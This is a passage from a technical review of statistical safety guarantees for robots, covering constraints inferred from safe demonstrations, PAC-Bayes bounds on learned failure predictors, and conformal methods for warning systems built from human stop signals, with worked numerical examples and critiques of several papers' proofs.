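But the resulting guarantee is weak. In the final theorem, where ε is per step, the learner's expected true cost on a new task exceeds the experts' by at most 3εT, plus a term for imperfect play in the game. A tolerance of 2 over ten steps is 0.2 per step, so the excess can reach 6. If every unsafe step costs 1 and the experts are always safe, 530 tasks guarantee only that the new policy averages at most six unsafe steps out of ten.

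The chance of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so requiring an excess of at most 0.05 turns the theorem into a "95% safe" statement about whole plans. That takes about 7.6 million tasks. It would still take about 850,000 if the excess were equal to the tolerance rather than three times the tolerance.

With the maze experiment's ten tasks and a set of 1,000 candidates, the tolerance is 1.46T, which exceeds the largest possible payoff. The experiment's neural network isn't limited to 1,000 candidates. Kim and colleagues also tested on the ten tasks they used for training. The experiment is evidence that several tasks help, but the bound doesn't account for its good results.

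Kim and colleagues give a bound on the number of samples, yet they say in their limitations that they ignore all finite-sample issues. The bound counts tasks and treats the expert's expected cost within each task as known, but in practice the learner estimates that cost from a few demonstrations (20 in their experiments). Part of the argument still holds with estimated costs, because even one demonstration gives an unbiased estimate with the same range, so Hoeffding's inequality still applies to the average over tasks.

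The requirement that experts be safe under every candidate rule is harder to check. If an expert breaks a candidate rule in one run out of twenty, the chance that 20 demonstrations contain no breach is 36%. The learner may then keep a rule stricter than the one the expert follows. With costs between 0 and 1, this mainly harms performance, since obeying an extra rule doesn't add to the true cost in the argument above.

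### What safe behaviour can identify

Kim and colleagues bound the cost of the policy but don't claim to recover c*. If two constraints differ only in states that no expert visits, we can't distinguish them using safe demonstrations.

They do give a condition under which recovery is possible. In a finite problem, a cost function has one number for each combination of state and action, and a policy's expected cost is linear in how often it uses each combination. The policies that exactly exhaust the permitted cost therefore lie on a plane. Each optimal expert that could earn more reward without the constraint gives one point on this plane. Determining the plane requires as many independent experts as there are combinations, and even then the cost function is known only up to scale. A maze with 100 cells and four moves per cell would need 400 experts.

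Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, apply the argument from forgone reward to short stretches of behaviour and combine it with conditions like those behind the KKT-based posteriors. Their algorithm learns the dynamics from safe demonstrations, perturbs the expert's actions over 24 simulated steps, and keeps the variants that would have earned more reward than the expert did. They prove that each of these variants must violate the constraint at some step if the expert is globally optimal and both the learned dynamics and the estimate of later rewards are exact. If a variant satisfied the constraint at every step, the expert could have done better by following it.

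In five simulated locomotion tasks with learned dynamics, 92% to 100% of the selected variants contained a real violation. Zhang and colleagues checked this against the true constraint, which a user with only safe data doesn't have. Their lemma also concerns the simulated training examples, so it gives no bound on the final policy. Policies trained with the learned constraint violated the true one on an average of 3 to 74 steps out of 1,000, depending on the task. These rates were lower than those of the main earlier offline method on all five tasks, but nobody could have predicted where in this range the rate for a new task would fall.

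### Staying inside the convex hull

Arguments from forgone reward require the learner to know what the expert was trying to achieve. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL, a method that does not need this knowledge. CoCoRL describes a policy by its feature expectations, the expected discounted totals of quantities such as time spent speeding. The true constraints are unknown limits on weighted sums of these totals.

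Suppose two drivers are both safe. One averages four minutes of speeding per trip and no tailgating, and the other averages four minutes of tailgating and no speeding. A policy that averages two minutes of each must be safe too. Whatever weights the safety constraint gives to speeding and tailgating, the policy's weighted sum is the average of the two drivers' sums, and neither of those exceeds the limit. The same holds for every weighted average of demonstrated policies, and the set of these averages is the convex hull of the demonstrations. CoCoRL finds the policy in this hull with the highest reward for the new task.

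The argument doesn't depend on the drivers' rewards, so it holds wherever they were going and however well they drove, as long as they were safe. With exact feature expectations, the guarantee is deterministic, and the planner can pick any point in the hull without weakening it.

In exchange, the method is very cautious. A driver who never speeds and never tailgates lies outside the hull of these two, so CoCoRL rejects that policy. The demonstrations do not establish that less speeding is better, and there may even be a minimum speed. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set is guaranteed to be safe, because for any policy outside the hull, some set of constraints permits all the demonstrations but forbids that policy.

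The learner must estimate the feature expectations from a limited number of trips. If every demonstrator's estimated cost is within ε of its true value, any weighted average of the estimates is also off by at most ε. Every policy in the estimated hull then exceeds the true limits by at most ε. A union bound over demonstrators and constraints turns this into a PAC guarantee.

The sample size that Lindner and colleagues give for CoCoRL's guarantee is probably too small, because their proof appears to omit a square from a concentration inequality. By Hoeffding's inequality, each demonstrator has to supply 355 trips when there are 20 demonstrators, three constraints, total costs between 0 and 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. This calculation also requires an upper limit on the number of constraints, which CoCoRL doesn't otherwise need.

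If a constraint violation of ε is unacceptable, the learner can put a confidence region around each estimate and use only policies that stay in the hull for all possible true values in those regions. Lindner and colleagues warn that this is slower to compute and can be overly conservative.

They also show why learning a penalty and adding it to the reward is not a substitute. Suppose there are two actions and the constraints allow each at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to choose each with probability one half. A penalty can make the actions equally rewarding, but then always choosing the same one is also optimal, but unsafe. If a new task favours one action, the old penalty no longer balances them. In simulated grid worlds, CoCoRL was consistently safe, while none of the penalty-based methods learned safe policies.

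### Covering decisions instead of constraints

*Conformal Inverse Optimization* (2024) applies conformal calibration to data that contain only people's decisions. The method learns a set of possible parameters for the objective behind those decisions, then recommends the decision that does best in the worst case over the set. The coverage guarantee is that, with a chosen probability, the set contains parameters that make a future observed decision optimal.

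A parameter set can cover a decision without containing the decision-maker's actual parameters. Suppose a driver pays a 4-euro toll to save ten minutes. Paying is optimal for any value of time above 0.40 euros a minute, so a set containing only 0.50 covers the decision even if the driver's time is really worth 3 euros a minute.

This may be good enough for an objective. If the objective is linear in the unknown parameters, the method also has bounds on how far its recommendations fall short of the optimum.

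Covering the demonstrations would not be enough for a constraint. A driver who follows a straight cliff edge takes the same path as if there were no cliff, like the robot that drives along a flat wall. A set containing only "no cliff" would cover every such demonstration and still let the planner drive off the edge. A safety guarantee requires the set to contain the true constraint, or one at least as strict along the planned path. Observed decisions can't provide a calibration score for that, because they don't show how far the learned constraint is from the true one.

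### Moving a constraint to a different robot

Even unlimited demonstrations may not reveal the rule the expert had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, distinguish the failure set, such as all positions inside a tree, from the set of states where failure has become inevitable. Control theorists call the second set, which includes the first, the backward reachable tube. A car that approaches a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so at that speed every position closer than 10 metres is in the tube.

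An expert who never hits the wall also never enters the tube, because entering it would mean hitting the wall later. Avoiding the wall and avoiding the tube therefore have the same optimal policies, so a learner can't tell from safe demonstrations which rule the expert follows. Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game between policies and constraints recovers exactly the tube. The proof assumes an expert random enough to visit every state outside the tube. With fewer demonstrations, the learned set may also include safe states that the expert never visited.

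They tested this on two simulated cars, one agile and one sluggish, with about 200 start-goal pairs for each. The learned sets resembled the tubes that a numerical solver computed, and the sluggish car's tube was larger. Errors remained where demonstrations were sparse.

The tube depends on the robot. If a car that can stop in 10 metres had brakes half as strong, it would need 20. A constraint learned from the car with weaker brakes and applied to the one with stronger brakes would keep it 20 metres from the wall when 10 would be enough.

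In the opposite direction, the result depends on the planner. If the weaker car plans its whole trajectory with a correct model of its own brakes, it starts braking 20 metres away, the distance it needs to stay out of the 10-metre tube. If it only checks whether its current state is in the learned set, the check still passes at 12 metres, where a crash is already inevitable. Kim and colleagues' task bound covers neither case because it assumes the dynamics stay the same.

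Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several robots and keeping only the states that all of them avoid. The result would approximate the failure set only as closely as the most agile robot allows. They also suggest using features that don't depend on the dynamics, and CoCoRL shows how that can work. If the true limits concern crashes and distance to other cars, a policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull is safe in any environment, provided the learner recomputes those expectations under the new dynamics.

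Lindner and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator by learning constraints among very defensive drivers and then planning among very aggressive ones. CoCoRL stayed safe, but an idealised imitation method that reused the demonstrated policies did not. In some runs, the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, so the car fell back on a default controller that waits in front of the intersection.

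## PAC-Bayes bounds on a learned failure predictor

A learner that has only safe demonstrations can't count its mistakes, because the data contain no violations. Developers who can let a robot fail, in simulation or behind a net, can record which runs crashed and use them to train a failure predictor. This model follows the sensor readings during a run and raises an alarm when it predicts a failure. The predictor is a learned constraint on runs, and developers can count its mistakes by comparing its alarms with the recorded outcomes.

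*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) uses PAC-Bayes theory to bound the error rate of learned failure predictors for a drone and a robot arm. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) had earlier applied the theory to the policy that controls the robot.

### The bound

The union bound lets developers choose from a finite list of predictors after seeing the data, but its correction grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors. A neural network has infinitely many possible weights, so the correction becomes infinite. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) presents PAC-Bayes bounds as a generalised union bound that also works for infinite sets, but applies to a distribution over predictors.

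The developers fix a distribution P over predictors before they see the data. Afterwards they choose another distribution, Q, which favours predictors that did well. Let r(Q) be the error rate on the n training runs, averaged over predictors drawn from Q, and let R(Q) be the same average on new runs. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training runs, every Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

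KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) over predictors drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on predictors to which P gave little weight. If P is uniform over M predictors and Q puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is ln M, as in the union bound. If Q spreads its weight evenly over 100 of them, the divergence is ln(M/100), so the bound is tighter when many similar predictors do equally well.

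Suppose the quadcopter has made 1,000 recorded flights, the average training error is 2%, KL(Q‖P) is 10 and δ is 0.05. Then ln(2√n/δ) is 7.14, and the square-root term is √(17.14/2,000), or 0.093. Adding this to the training error gives a bound of 11.3%. Lowering δ to 0.001 raises the bound only to 12.3%. Halving the square-root term takes roughly four times as many flights.

A tighter version compares the two error rates by their own divergence, kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)):

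kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.0171, and the largest R(Q) that satisfies the inequality is about 5.8%. The square-root form is looser because it allows for as much sampling noise at an error rate of 2% as at 50%, even though low rates vary much less between data sets.

### Why the bound holds for every Q

Maurer (2004) gives a short proof in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*. Let h be a single predictor, fixed in advance, with training error r(h) and true error R(h). Maurer shows that for n ≥ 8, the average of exp(n·kl(r(h)‖R(h))) over possible data sets is at most 2√n, whatever the true error is.

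Averaging this exponential over predictors drawn from P gives a quantity X. Because P doesn't depend on the data, we can swap the order of averaging, so the mean of X over data sets is also at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, X exceeds 2√n/δ for at most a fraction δ of data sets.

The change-of-measure inequality introduces Q. For any function, the average under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under P. Applied to n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)), the inequality bounds the average under Q by KL(Q‖P) + ln X. Since kl is convex, the divergence between the two average error rates is at most the average divergence. Dividing by n gives the tighter bound, and Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)², turns it into the square-root form.

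The randomness of the data matters only for X. Once X is small enough, the remaining steps hold for all Q at once, including one the developers chose using the data.

### How P and Q differ from a Bayesian prior and posterior

People call P the prior and Q the posterior, but Majumdar and colleagues stress that P need not be true in any Bayesian sense and that Q need not come from Bayes' rule. With a Gaussian process, a kernel that varied too slowly gave a stated risk of 5% when the actual risk was 20%. A bad P can loosen a PAC-Bayes bound but can't invalidate it. If it raised KL(Q‖P) to 500 in the quadcopter example, the bound would be 52%, which is too high to be useful.

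Developers can therefore choose the prior P for convenience. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which concerns language models, uses a prior that gives higher probability to models with shorter descriptions. If the prior probability halves with every extra bit, each bit adds ln 2 to the KL divergence, so a divergence of 10 corresponds to about 14 bits.

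The bound also provides less information than a Bayesian posterior. It limits the error averaged over predictors drawn from Q and over new runs, but does not give the probability that the current run will fail. Suppose 95% of the predictors under Q are perfect and the other 5% are always wrong. The average error is 5%, but an operator who draws one predictor and keeps it has a 5% chance of getting one that is always wrong. Drawing a new predictor for each run spreads that risk across runs.

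A majority vote of the predictors, weighted by Q, avoids the random draw but has a weaker guarantee. The vote can be wrong on an input only if predictors with at least half of the total weight are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice the predictors' weighted average. Majumdar and colleagues list guarantees for deterministic robot policies as future work.

### Whole environments as data points

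Consecutive camera images from one flight are far from independent. Majumdar and colleagues therefore treat a whole environment, such as an obstacle course or an object to grasp, as one data point. They run a policy in it from start to finish and record a single cost between 0 and 1. The environments must be independent draws from one distribution, but the time steps within a run can depend on each other in any way.

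In the first experiment, a simulated ground robot had to avoid cylinders, and the learner chose a distribution over 50 steering rules. With δ = 0.01, the bound on the collision rate was 17.8% with 100 training environments, 12.1% with 1,000 and 9.6% with 10,000. The true rate was between 8% and 9% in all three cases. For a neural network that grasps objects, training on 2,000 objects gave a bound of 29.4% on the failure rate, and the network failed on 18% of 1,000 new objects. A real drone with a bound of 11.4% on its failure rate failed in two of 20 trials.

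These bounds allow for policy-induced shift because the learner evaluates each policy on the states that policy reaches. As with Kim and colleagues' bound over tasks, the environments must not change with the policy. Developers also need a simulator or a place where crashes are acceptable, and they must be able to recognise a failure when it happens.

### Predicting the failures of a drone and an arm

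Farid and colleagues keep the control policy fixed and train only the failure predictor. Their drone's policy uses a depth image to choose among preset manoeuvres. The predictor is a neural network that receives the four latest depth images 20 times a second, and the drone stops and lands when the predictor raises an alarm. They tested it on courses with randomly placed obstacles and on harder courses with extra obstacles hidden behind the visible ones. They also tested a robot arm that had to lift one of three mugs without pressing on it too hard, using three policies of different quality.

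The drone experiment used 10,000 simulated environments to train P and another 10,000 to choose Q and compute the bound. The arm experiment used 5,000 for each. The error rates in the table include both missed failures and false alarms.

| Task | Policy's failure rate (simulation) | Bound on prediction error | Prediction error in simulation | Prediction errors on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
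| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | unclear |

The simulated error rates are two to three percentage points below their bounds, which is tight for neural networks. The hardware results are weaker evidence. The middle arm policy had four errors in 30 trials, a rate slightly above the bound, but 30 trials are too few to refute the bound, which applies only to simulated environments anyway. For the worst arm policy, the reported outcomes account for only 20 of the 30 trials. The drone never crashed without an alarm, but only 11 of its 30 flights would have ended in a crash. A predictor that missed 15% of crashes would still catch all 11 about one time in six.

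PAC-Bayes may not have been needed here. The developers used half of the environments to train P, but they could instead have trained a single predictor on that half and counted its errors on the other. For the drone, with 10,000 test environments and δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.5 percentage points, so a predictor with an error rate of 10.1% would usually get a bound of about 11.6%, compared with 12.8% from PAC-Bayes. PAC-Bayes is better if the second half of the data improves the predictor enough to make up the difference, or if there are too few data to set half aside.

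Farid and colleagues also compare their method with conformal warning systems, whose guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. On a toy problem, the conformal predictors met a 5% target on average, but many individual predictors exceeded it. Reducing the share of such predictors is fairly easy for split conformal prediction, since moving the threshold a few places up the list of scores gives a PAC guarantee, although Farid and colleagues describe it as non-trivial.

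### When failures are rare

The arm's best policy fails in 12.4% of runs, so a predictor that never raised an alarm would have an error rate of 12.4%. The guaranteed 8.7% isn't much better. On its own, it doesn't rule out a predictor that misses 70% of the failures and raises no false alarms.

Farid and colleagues show with a small example that more data won't necessarily help a failure predictor. A robot observes a number o, and the environment adds a hidden disturbance. Both are uniform between −1 and 1, and the run fails if their sum is at least 1. For positive o, the chance of failure is o/2, which never exceeds one half. Even a learner that knows the distribution exactly would therefore minimize its error rate by always predicting success, which is wrong 12.5% of the time and misses every failure.

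They therefore derive a class-conditional bound, which limits the miss rate (the share of failures without an alarm) and the false-alarm rate, separately or in any weighted mix. The miss rate is the probability of a missed failure divided by the probability p of a failure. Since p is unknown, they use a lower bound estimated from the data. Dividing by p also magnifies the margin, so in the quadcopter example a margin of 9.3 percentage points becomes 93 if one flight in ten fails.

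Farid and colleagues remark that achieving a given bound requires only a fixed number of failures, however rare failures are. Their formula doesn't seem to support this. It divides the PAC-Bayes margin by the failure probability p, which makes the margin proportional to 1/(p√n) for n runs. For a fixed margin, the required number of failures, np, therefore grows as 1/p. With KL = 10, δ = 0.05 and p = 1%, a margin of 10 percentage points would require about 11 million runs, of which 110,000 fail.

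The remark holds if one applies the ordinary theorem to the failed runs alone. These are independent draws from the distribution of failures, and the error rate on that distribution is the miss rate. About 850 failures then give the same margin. Collecting them takes about 85,000 runs at p = 1%, and about 850,000 for a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that very reliable policies are a problem for statistical methods in general.

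### When the robot or its surroundings change

In the training runs, the policy flies the drone without interference, but in deployment an alarm stops the drone. The bound on missed failures still holds, because a missed failure is a crash with no alarm before it, and until the first alarm a flight is the same as it would have been without the predictor.

Farid and colleagues count an alarm as correct if it comes at any time before the crash, so an alarm a tenth of a second before impact would count, even though the drone takes about half a second to stop. They train the predictor to raise the alarm early enough for the drone to stop, but their definition of an error doesn't require this.

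The bound no longer applies if the policy changes. A retrained policy, or a planner that searches for flights without alarms, may crash in situations that the predictor handles badly. To regain a guarantee, the developers could treat the policy, the alarm and the emergency landing as one system and apply Majumdar and colleagues' method to it. They would run each candidate system in every training environment and count the actual crashes. The new guarantee would still depend on the surroundings not reacting to the system, which would be false if people in a hall learned to walk closer to a quadcopter that always stops.

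The environments may also come from a new distribution. Majumdar and colleagues give a bound that holds if the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is at most B. They trained a robot among mostly small obstacles and sought a guarantee for larger ones, with B = 0.082. With 5,000 training environments, allowing for this shift raised the bound on the collision rate from 7.0% to 19.7%, while the measured rate among the larger obstacles was about 8%. The ordinary bound would probably have failed for the larger obstacles, since even a policy trained on them collided 7.9% of the time. The wider bound held but was very conservative, and the user has to supply B because the training environments contain no information about it.

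### No direct bound for inferred constraints

Searches of the preprint literature turned up no PAC-Bayes bound on the violation rate of a constraint inferred from demonstrations. This is probably because the PAC-Bayes theorem requires a measured error on each training case, which safe demonstrations don't provide.

The closest result is Kim and colleagues' bound, which uses the experts' forgone reward and a union bound over a finite set of constraints. One could try to replace the logarithm of the number of constraints with a KL divergence, though the rest of the proof would then have to work for a random constraint. The bound would still be too loose to be useful in their maze experiment, where ten tasks of T steps and δ = 0.05 would give a margin of 0.98T even if the divergence were zero.

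*VRM* (2026) gives a PAC-Bayes bound on how often a reward model trained on human comparisons ranks a pair wrongly, assuming the pairs are independent draws from one distribution. Correct rankings don't determine which outputs are unacceptable, and the distribution changes once a policy optimises the reward. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) argues that a theory of learning from human feedback has to account for this shift, because the policy can move to outputs where the reward model is less reliable.

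Basic PAC-Bayes bounds assume bounded losses and independent data. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that typical reinforcement learning violates both assumptions, and describes an extension to unbounded losses. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) lists versions for dependent data such as Markov chains. The missing labels remain a problem with either extension.

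### A Bayesian reading of conformal thresholds

PAC-Bayes uses Bayesian vocabulary to state a guarantee over repeated data sets. Conversely, *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) interprets conformal methods as statements about a posterior. These methods include conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from coverage to the expected value of a bounded loss. Given n calibration losses and a largest possible loss B, conformal risk control picks the least cautious setting for which (sum of the losses + B)/(n + 1) is at most the target level α. It requires that the loss never rise as the setting becomes more cautious.

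The expected loss is the area under the quantile function, which gives the loss at each rank between 0 and 1. The n calibration losses are points on this curve, but their ranks are unknown. For independent draws from any continuous distribution, these ranks divide the interval into n + 1 gaps whose lengths follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, so every way of dividing the interval is equally likely. Snell and Griffiths bound the loss in each gap by the loss at its upper end, using the maximum loss B for the last gap. This gives a distribution for an upper bound on the expected loss.

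The mean of this distribution is (sum of the losses + B)/(n + 1), which is the quantity that conformal risk control keeps below α. Snell and Griffiths instead require that the upper bound be at most α with 95% probability. For simple coverage, this again gives the Beta distribution and the same threshold as the PAC calculation.

Conformal risk control and the stricter rule were compared over 10,000 random calibration sets. In a simulation with ten calibration losses and α = 0.4, the true risk exceeded α in 20.9% of trials with conformal risk control and 0.11% with the stricter rule. The stricter rule was much more conservative, with an average risk of 0.18 instead of 0.34. On a task of listing the objects in photographs, with 1,000 calibration images, the risk exceeded the target in 43.8% of trials with conformal risk control and 5.1% with the stricter rule, which increased the average prediction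 set only from 2.93 to 3.04 labels. With a PAC method based on Hoeffding's inequality, the risk never exceeded the target, but the sets averaged 3.57 labels.

Snell and Griffiths claim that their bound on the posterior holds for any prior consistent with the data, which seems too strong. An operator who starts out almost certain of a particular bad loss distribution will still believe in it after ten mild losses, whatever the Dirichlet calculation gives. The claim holds only if the sizes of the observed losses carry no information about their ranks, and this is usually false under an informative prior. The experiments don't depend on the Bayesian interpretation, because they measure how often a calibration set leads to excessive risk, which is what a PAC guarantee controls.

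Snell and Griffiths motivate their method by quoting the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who imagined an astronaut wanting a probability for a particular spacecraft rather than for an imaginary population of similar ones. Their method conditions on the operator's actual calibration set, but it bounds the average loss over future cases and assumes that those cases are independent draws from the calibration distribution. It therefore still would not give the astronaut a probability for that particular spacecraft.

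## A conformal set of unsafe states learned from human stop signals

Farid and colleagues used 20,000 simulated environments to train and certify their drone's failure predictor, and the simulator could detect every crash automatically. If only a person can tell whether a run was safe, someone has to watch each one, and there may be just a few dozen failures to learn from. Feldman and colleagues designed a warning system for this situation. A person watches a fixed policy control the robot, usually in simulation, and stops any run that looks unsafe. The system uses the states where the person stopped a run to construct a region of suspected unsafe states, and raises an alarm when the robot enters that region.

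Each run ends when the robot reaches its goal, the person stops it, or time runs out. The last state of a stopped run, called the error state, is therefore the first one the person considered unsafe. If the runs are independent, the error states are independent draws from one unknown distribution that depends on the policy, the starting positions and the person. The region should contain the next error state with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the miss rate the user will accept.

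### A single precomputed radius

The score of a state x is its distance to the nearest known error state, so a low score means that x resembles a state where the person stopped a run. Any measure of dissimilarity can serve as the distance. A poor choice causes more false alarms but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

Full conformal prediction would normally repeat the calculation for every state x the robot visits. It treats x as one more error state and scores each of the N + 1 states by its distance to the nearest of the others. Let αᵢ be the distance from the i-th error state to the nearest other error state before x is added. With x included, the i-th score is the smaller of αᵢ and the distance from that error state to x.

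Feldman and colleagues prove that the user can skip this step and compare x with the αᵢ directly. Each αᵢ is at least as large as the score it replaces, so the threshold is no lower than in the full procedure, and the coverage guarantee still holds. Because the αᵢ don't depend on x, the threshold is a single radius r that the user computes once, before deployment.

If the distance is the same in both directions, the shortcut gives exactly the same region as the full procedure. Suppose a person has stopped a quadcopter at 0, 1, 3 and 7 metres along a corridor, so the αᵢ are 1, 1, 2 and 4. For ε = 0.4, the conformal rule sets the threshold r to the third smallest αᵢ, which is 2. A state at 5.5 metres is 1.5 metres from the nearest error state, so it lies in the region. The full procedure would shorten the last distance from 4 to 1.5 and lower the threshold to 1.5, but the state would still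 pass. In general, adding x can reduce an error state's score only to the distance between the two, and the score of x is never larger than that distance.

The method needs no held-out data because it compares each error state with the others, just as it compares a new state with the known error states. With Euclidean distance, the region contains every state within r of at least one error state, so it is a union of N balls of radius r.

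With N = 25 and ε = 0.2, the rule picks the 21st smallest αᵢ, since ⌈26 × 0.8⌉ = 21. With only 25 values, the user can't enforce a miss rate below 1/26, or about 3.8%. Enforcing a miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 error states.

The expected coverage is also at most 1 − ε + 2/(N + 1), so in this example it lies between 80% and about 88%. The proof gives a slightly narrower range for these numbers, from 21/26 to 22/26, or 81% to 85%. Ordinary conformal prediction has 1/(N + 1) in place of 2/(N + 1). The limit is looser here because two error states that are each other's nearest neighbours tie, with the same αᵢ. The upper limit shows that the region doesn't catch many more error states than the user asked for, but it doesn't limit how many safe states the balls also contain.

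These figures are averages over possible sets of 25 error states. If the score didn't depend on the other error states, the method would reduce to split conformal prediction and the realised coverage would follow a Beta(21, 5) distribution. About 42% of data sets would then give coverage below 80%, and about 9% would give coverage below 70%. Feldman and colleagues don't prove such a formula for the nearest-neighbour score. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 30 error states each and found that the average coverage was within the proven limits, while coverage for individual data sets varied around that average. A user with only one set of 25 stops should probably allow for similar variation.

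### Adding the safe runs

Balls around error states can also cover places where the robot often flies safely. The data also include safe runs, and the user can add states from them to make the region more selective. The new score is the squared distance to the nearest error state minus the squared distance to the nearest safe state. A state surrounded by safe ones now gets a high score even if an error state is fairly close.

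The subtracted term depends only on x, so the whole expression is still a nearest-neighbour score, though with a measure of dissimilarity that is no longer symmetric. The same shortcut therefore works. For an error state xᵢ and a safe state yⱼ, the condition for x to be in the region is

‖x − xᵢ‖² − ‖x − yⱼ‖² ≤ r.

When we expand the squares, ‖x‖² cancels and leaves a linear inequality:

2(yⱼ − xᵢ)·x ≤ r + ‖yⱼ‖² − ‖xᵢ‖².

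Each safe state thus contributes a flat boundary. The part of the region that belongs to xᵢ is the polyhedron inside all of these boundaries, and the full region is the union of the N polyhedra. For r = 0, the region contains exactly the points that are at least as close to some error state as to any safe state. A larger r moves the boundaries towards the safe states.

We have a statistical reason to expect few false alarms from this score. If we knew the probability densities of safe and unsafe states, the test with the fewest false alarms at a given miss rate would compare their ratio with a threshold. Feldman and colleagues show that their score approximates the logarithm of this ratio if we estimate the two densities with narrow Gaussian curves around the data points. With only 25 error states in nine dimensions, these estimates are crude, so the argument makes the score plausible but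 doesn't show that it is close to optimal.

The lower limit on coverage still holds with the new score, and the upper limit becomes 1 − ε + 1/(N + 1) + 1/N, again about 88% in the example. The proof of the upper limit appears to have a gap. It selects the error states with the largest αᵢ and assumes that a new state is no more likely than any old state to be nearest to them. But these error states were selected because their old neighbours are far away, which makes a new state more likely to be closer. The lower limit, on which the miss rate depends, doesn't rely on this step. In simulations, the average coverage stayed within both limits.

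### From one state to a whole run

A robot checks the region at every time step, and successive states are strongly dependent. Chou and colleagues had to integrate over all the states in a plan to get a probability for the whole plan. Feldman and colleagues need only the last state. If a run becomes unsafe, then

Pr(no alarm during the run) ≤ Pr(last state outside the region) ≤ ε,

where both probabilities are conditional on the run becoming unsafe. The first inequality holds because a run without any alarm has no alarm at its last state either. The second holds because the last state of an unsafe run is a new error state, drawn from the same distribution as the N known ones. The dependence between earlier states doesn't matter, since extra checks along the way can only add alarms.

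The share of all runs that become unsafe without warning should be at most ε times the policy's failure rate. In the main simulation, 52% of the demonstration runs ended in a collision, so with ε = 0.2, at most 0.2 × 52% = 10.4% of runs should collide without warning. A user who wants at most 5% can choose ε = 0.05/0.52, or about 0.096.

The failure rate is itself an estimate. A rate of 52% with 25 collisions implies about 48 runs, and a 95% confidence interval from so few runs reaches about 66%. If the true rate were 66%, the limit on unwarned collisions would be 13%. Feldman and colleagues mention that users can replace the estimate with a more conservative bound.

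An alarm at the last state counts as a success, so, as with Farid and colleagues' predictor, an alarm can count even if it comes too late to help. To label unsafe states earlier, the person can stop a run when a collision seems imminent, or someone can go back through the recordings and mark the state several steps before each failure. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes another option, which combines nearest-neighbour classification and conformal prediction with a model that predicts the future state.

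The guarantee still holds if the system lands or hands over control after an alarm, as it did for Farid and colleagues' drone. Steering around the region changes where failures happen, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Warning experiments

In the main simulation, a quadcopter had to reach the centre of a room with four obstacles that its planner didn't know about. Its nine-dimensional state covered position, orientation and velocity. The simulator ended a run on collision, so it acted as a labeller with a precise definition of safety. With 25 error states and ε = 0.2, none of 50 new runs collided when alarms were allowed to end them. Feldman and colleagues reported a 4% collision rate for this test in the first version of their paper.

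Both results are well below 10.4%. If the true rate were 10.4%, the chance of no collisions in 50 runs would be about 0.4%, so this system was probably safer than its bound. This is expected because the bound counts only the alarm at the last state, and a quadcopter heading for an obstacle usually passes through other suspect states first.

A larger test repeated the procedure 20 times, each time with 25 new unsafe runs and the safe runs collected along with them. Each resulting system was evaluated on 500 test runs. The share of runs that collided without warning stayed below ε times the failure rate for ε from 1/26 to 25/26. The same held for two simpler scores, one using only the distance to error states and the other only the distance to safe states. The combined score gave fewer false alarms than either. The score based on safe states did poorly because new runs often started far from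 any recorded safe run.

Feldman and colleagues compared their nearest-neighbour method with a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network, each with and without extra weight on the rarer class. Standard training does not control these classifiers' miss rates, so the researchers applied split conformal prediction, using 15 of the 25 unsafe runs to fit each classifier and the other ten to calibrate it. The nearest-neighbour method had fewer false alarms at the same miss rate than all of them except the weighted random forest, which did about equally well.

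The nearest-neighbour score's main advantage is that it uses all 25 error states for both scoring and calibration. This lets it guarantee a miss rate as low as 3.8%, whereas a classifier with ten calibration states can't guarantee one below 1/11, about 9%. The weighted random forest's results show that the nearest-neighbour score isn't unusually good at telling safe from unsafe states. Full conformal prediction would give the forest the same 3.8%, but only by refitting it 26 times for every state the quadcopter visits.

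The next experiment used human labels. A neural network flew a simulated quadcopter towards a gate using camera images, and a single annotator, one of the authors, watched 200 recorded runs. The annotator stopped 45 of them, believing the quadcopter had veered too far to get through. Distances between raw images are a poor measure of safety, so the experimenters compressed each image to 400 numbers before applying the score. The compression method must not have been trained on the error states, because training on them would make them differ from new error states.

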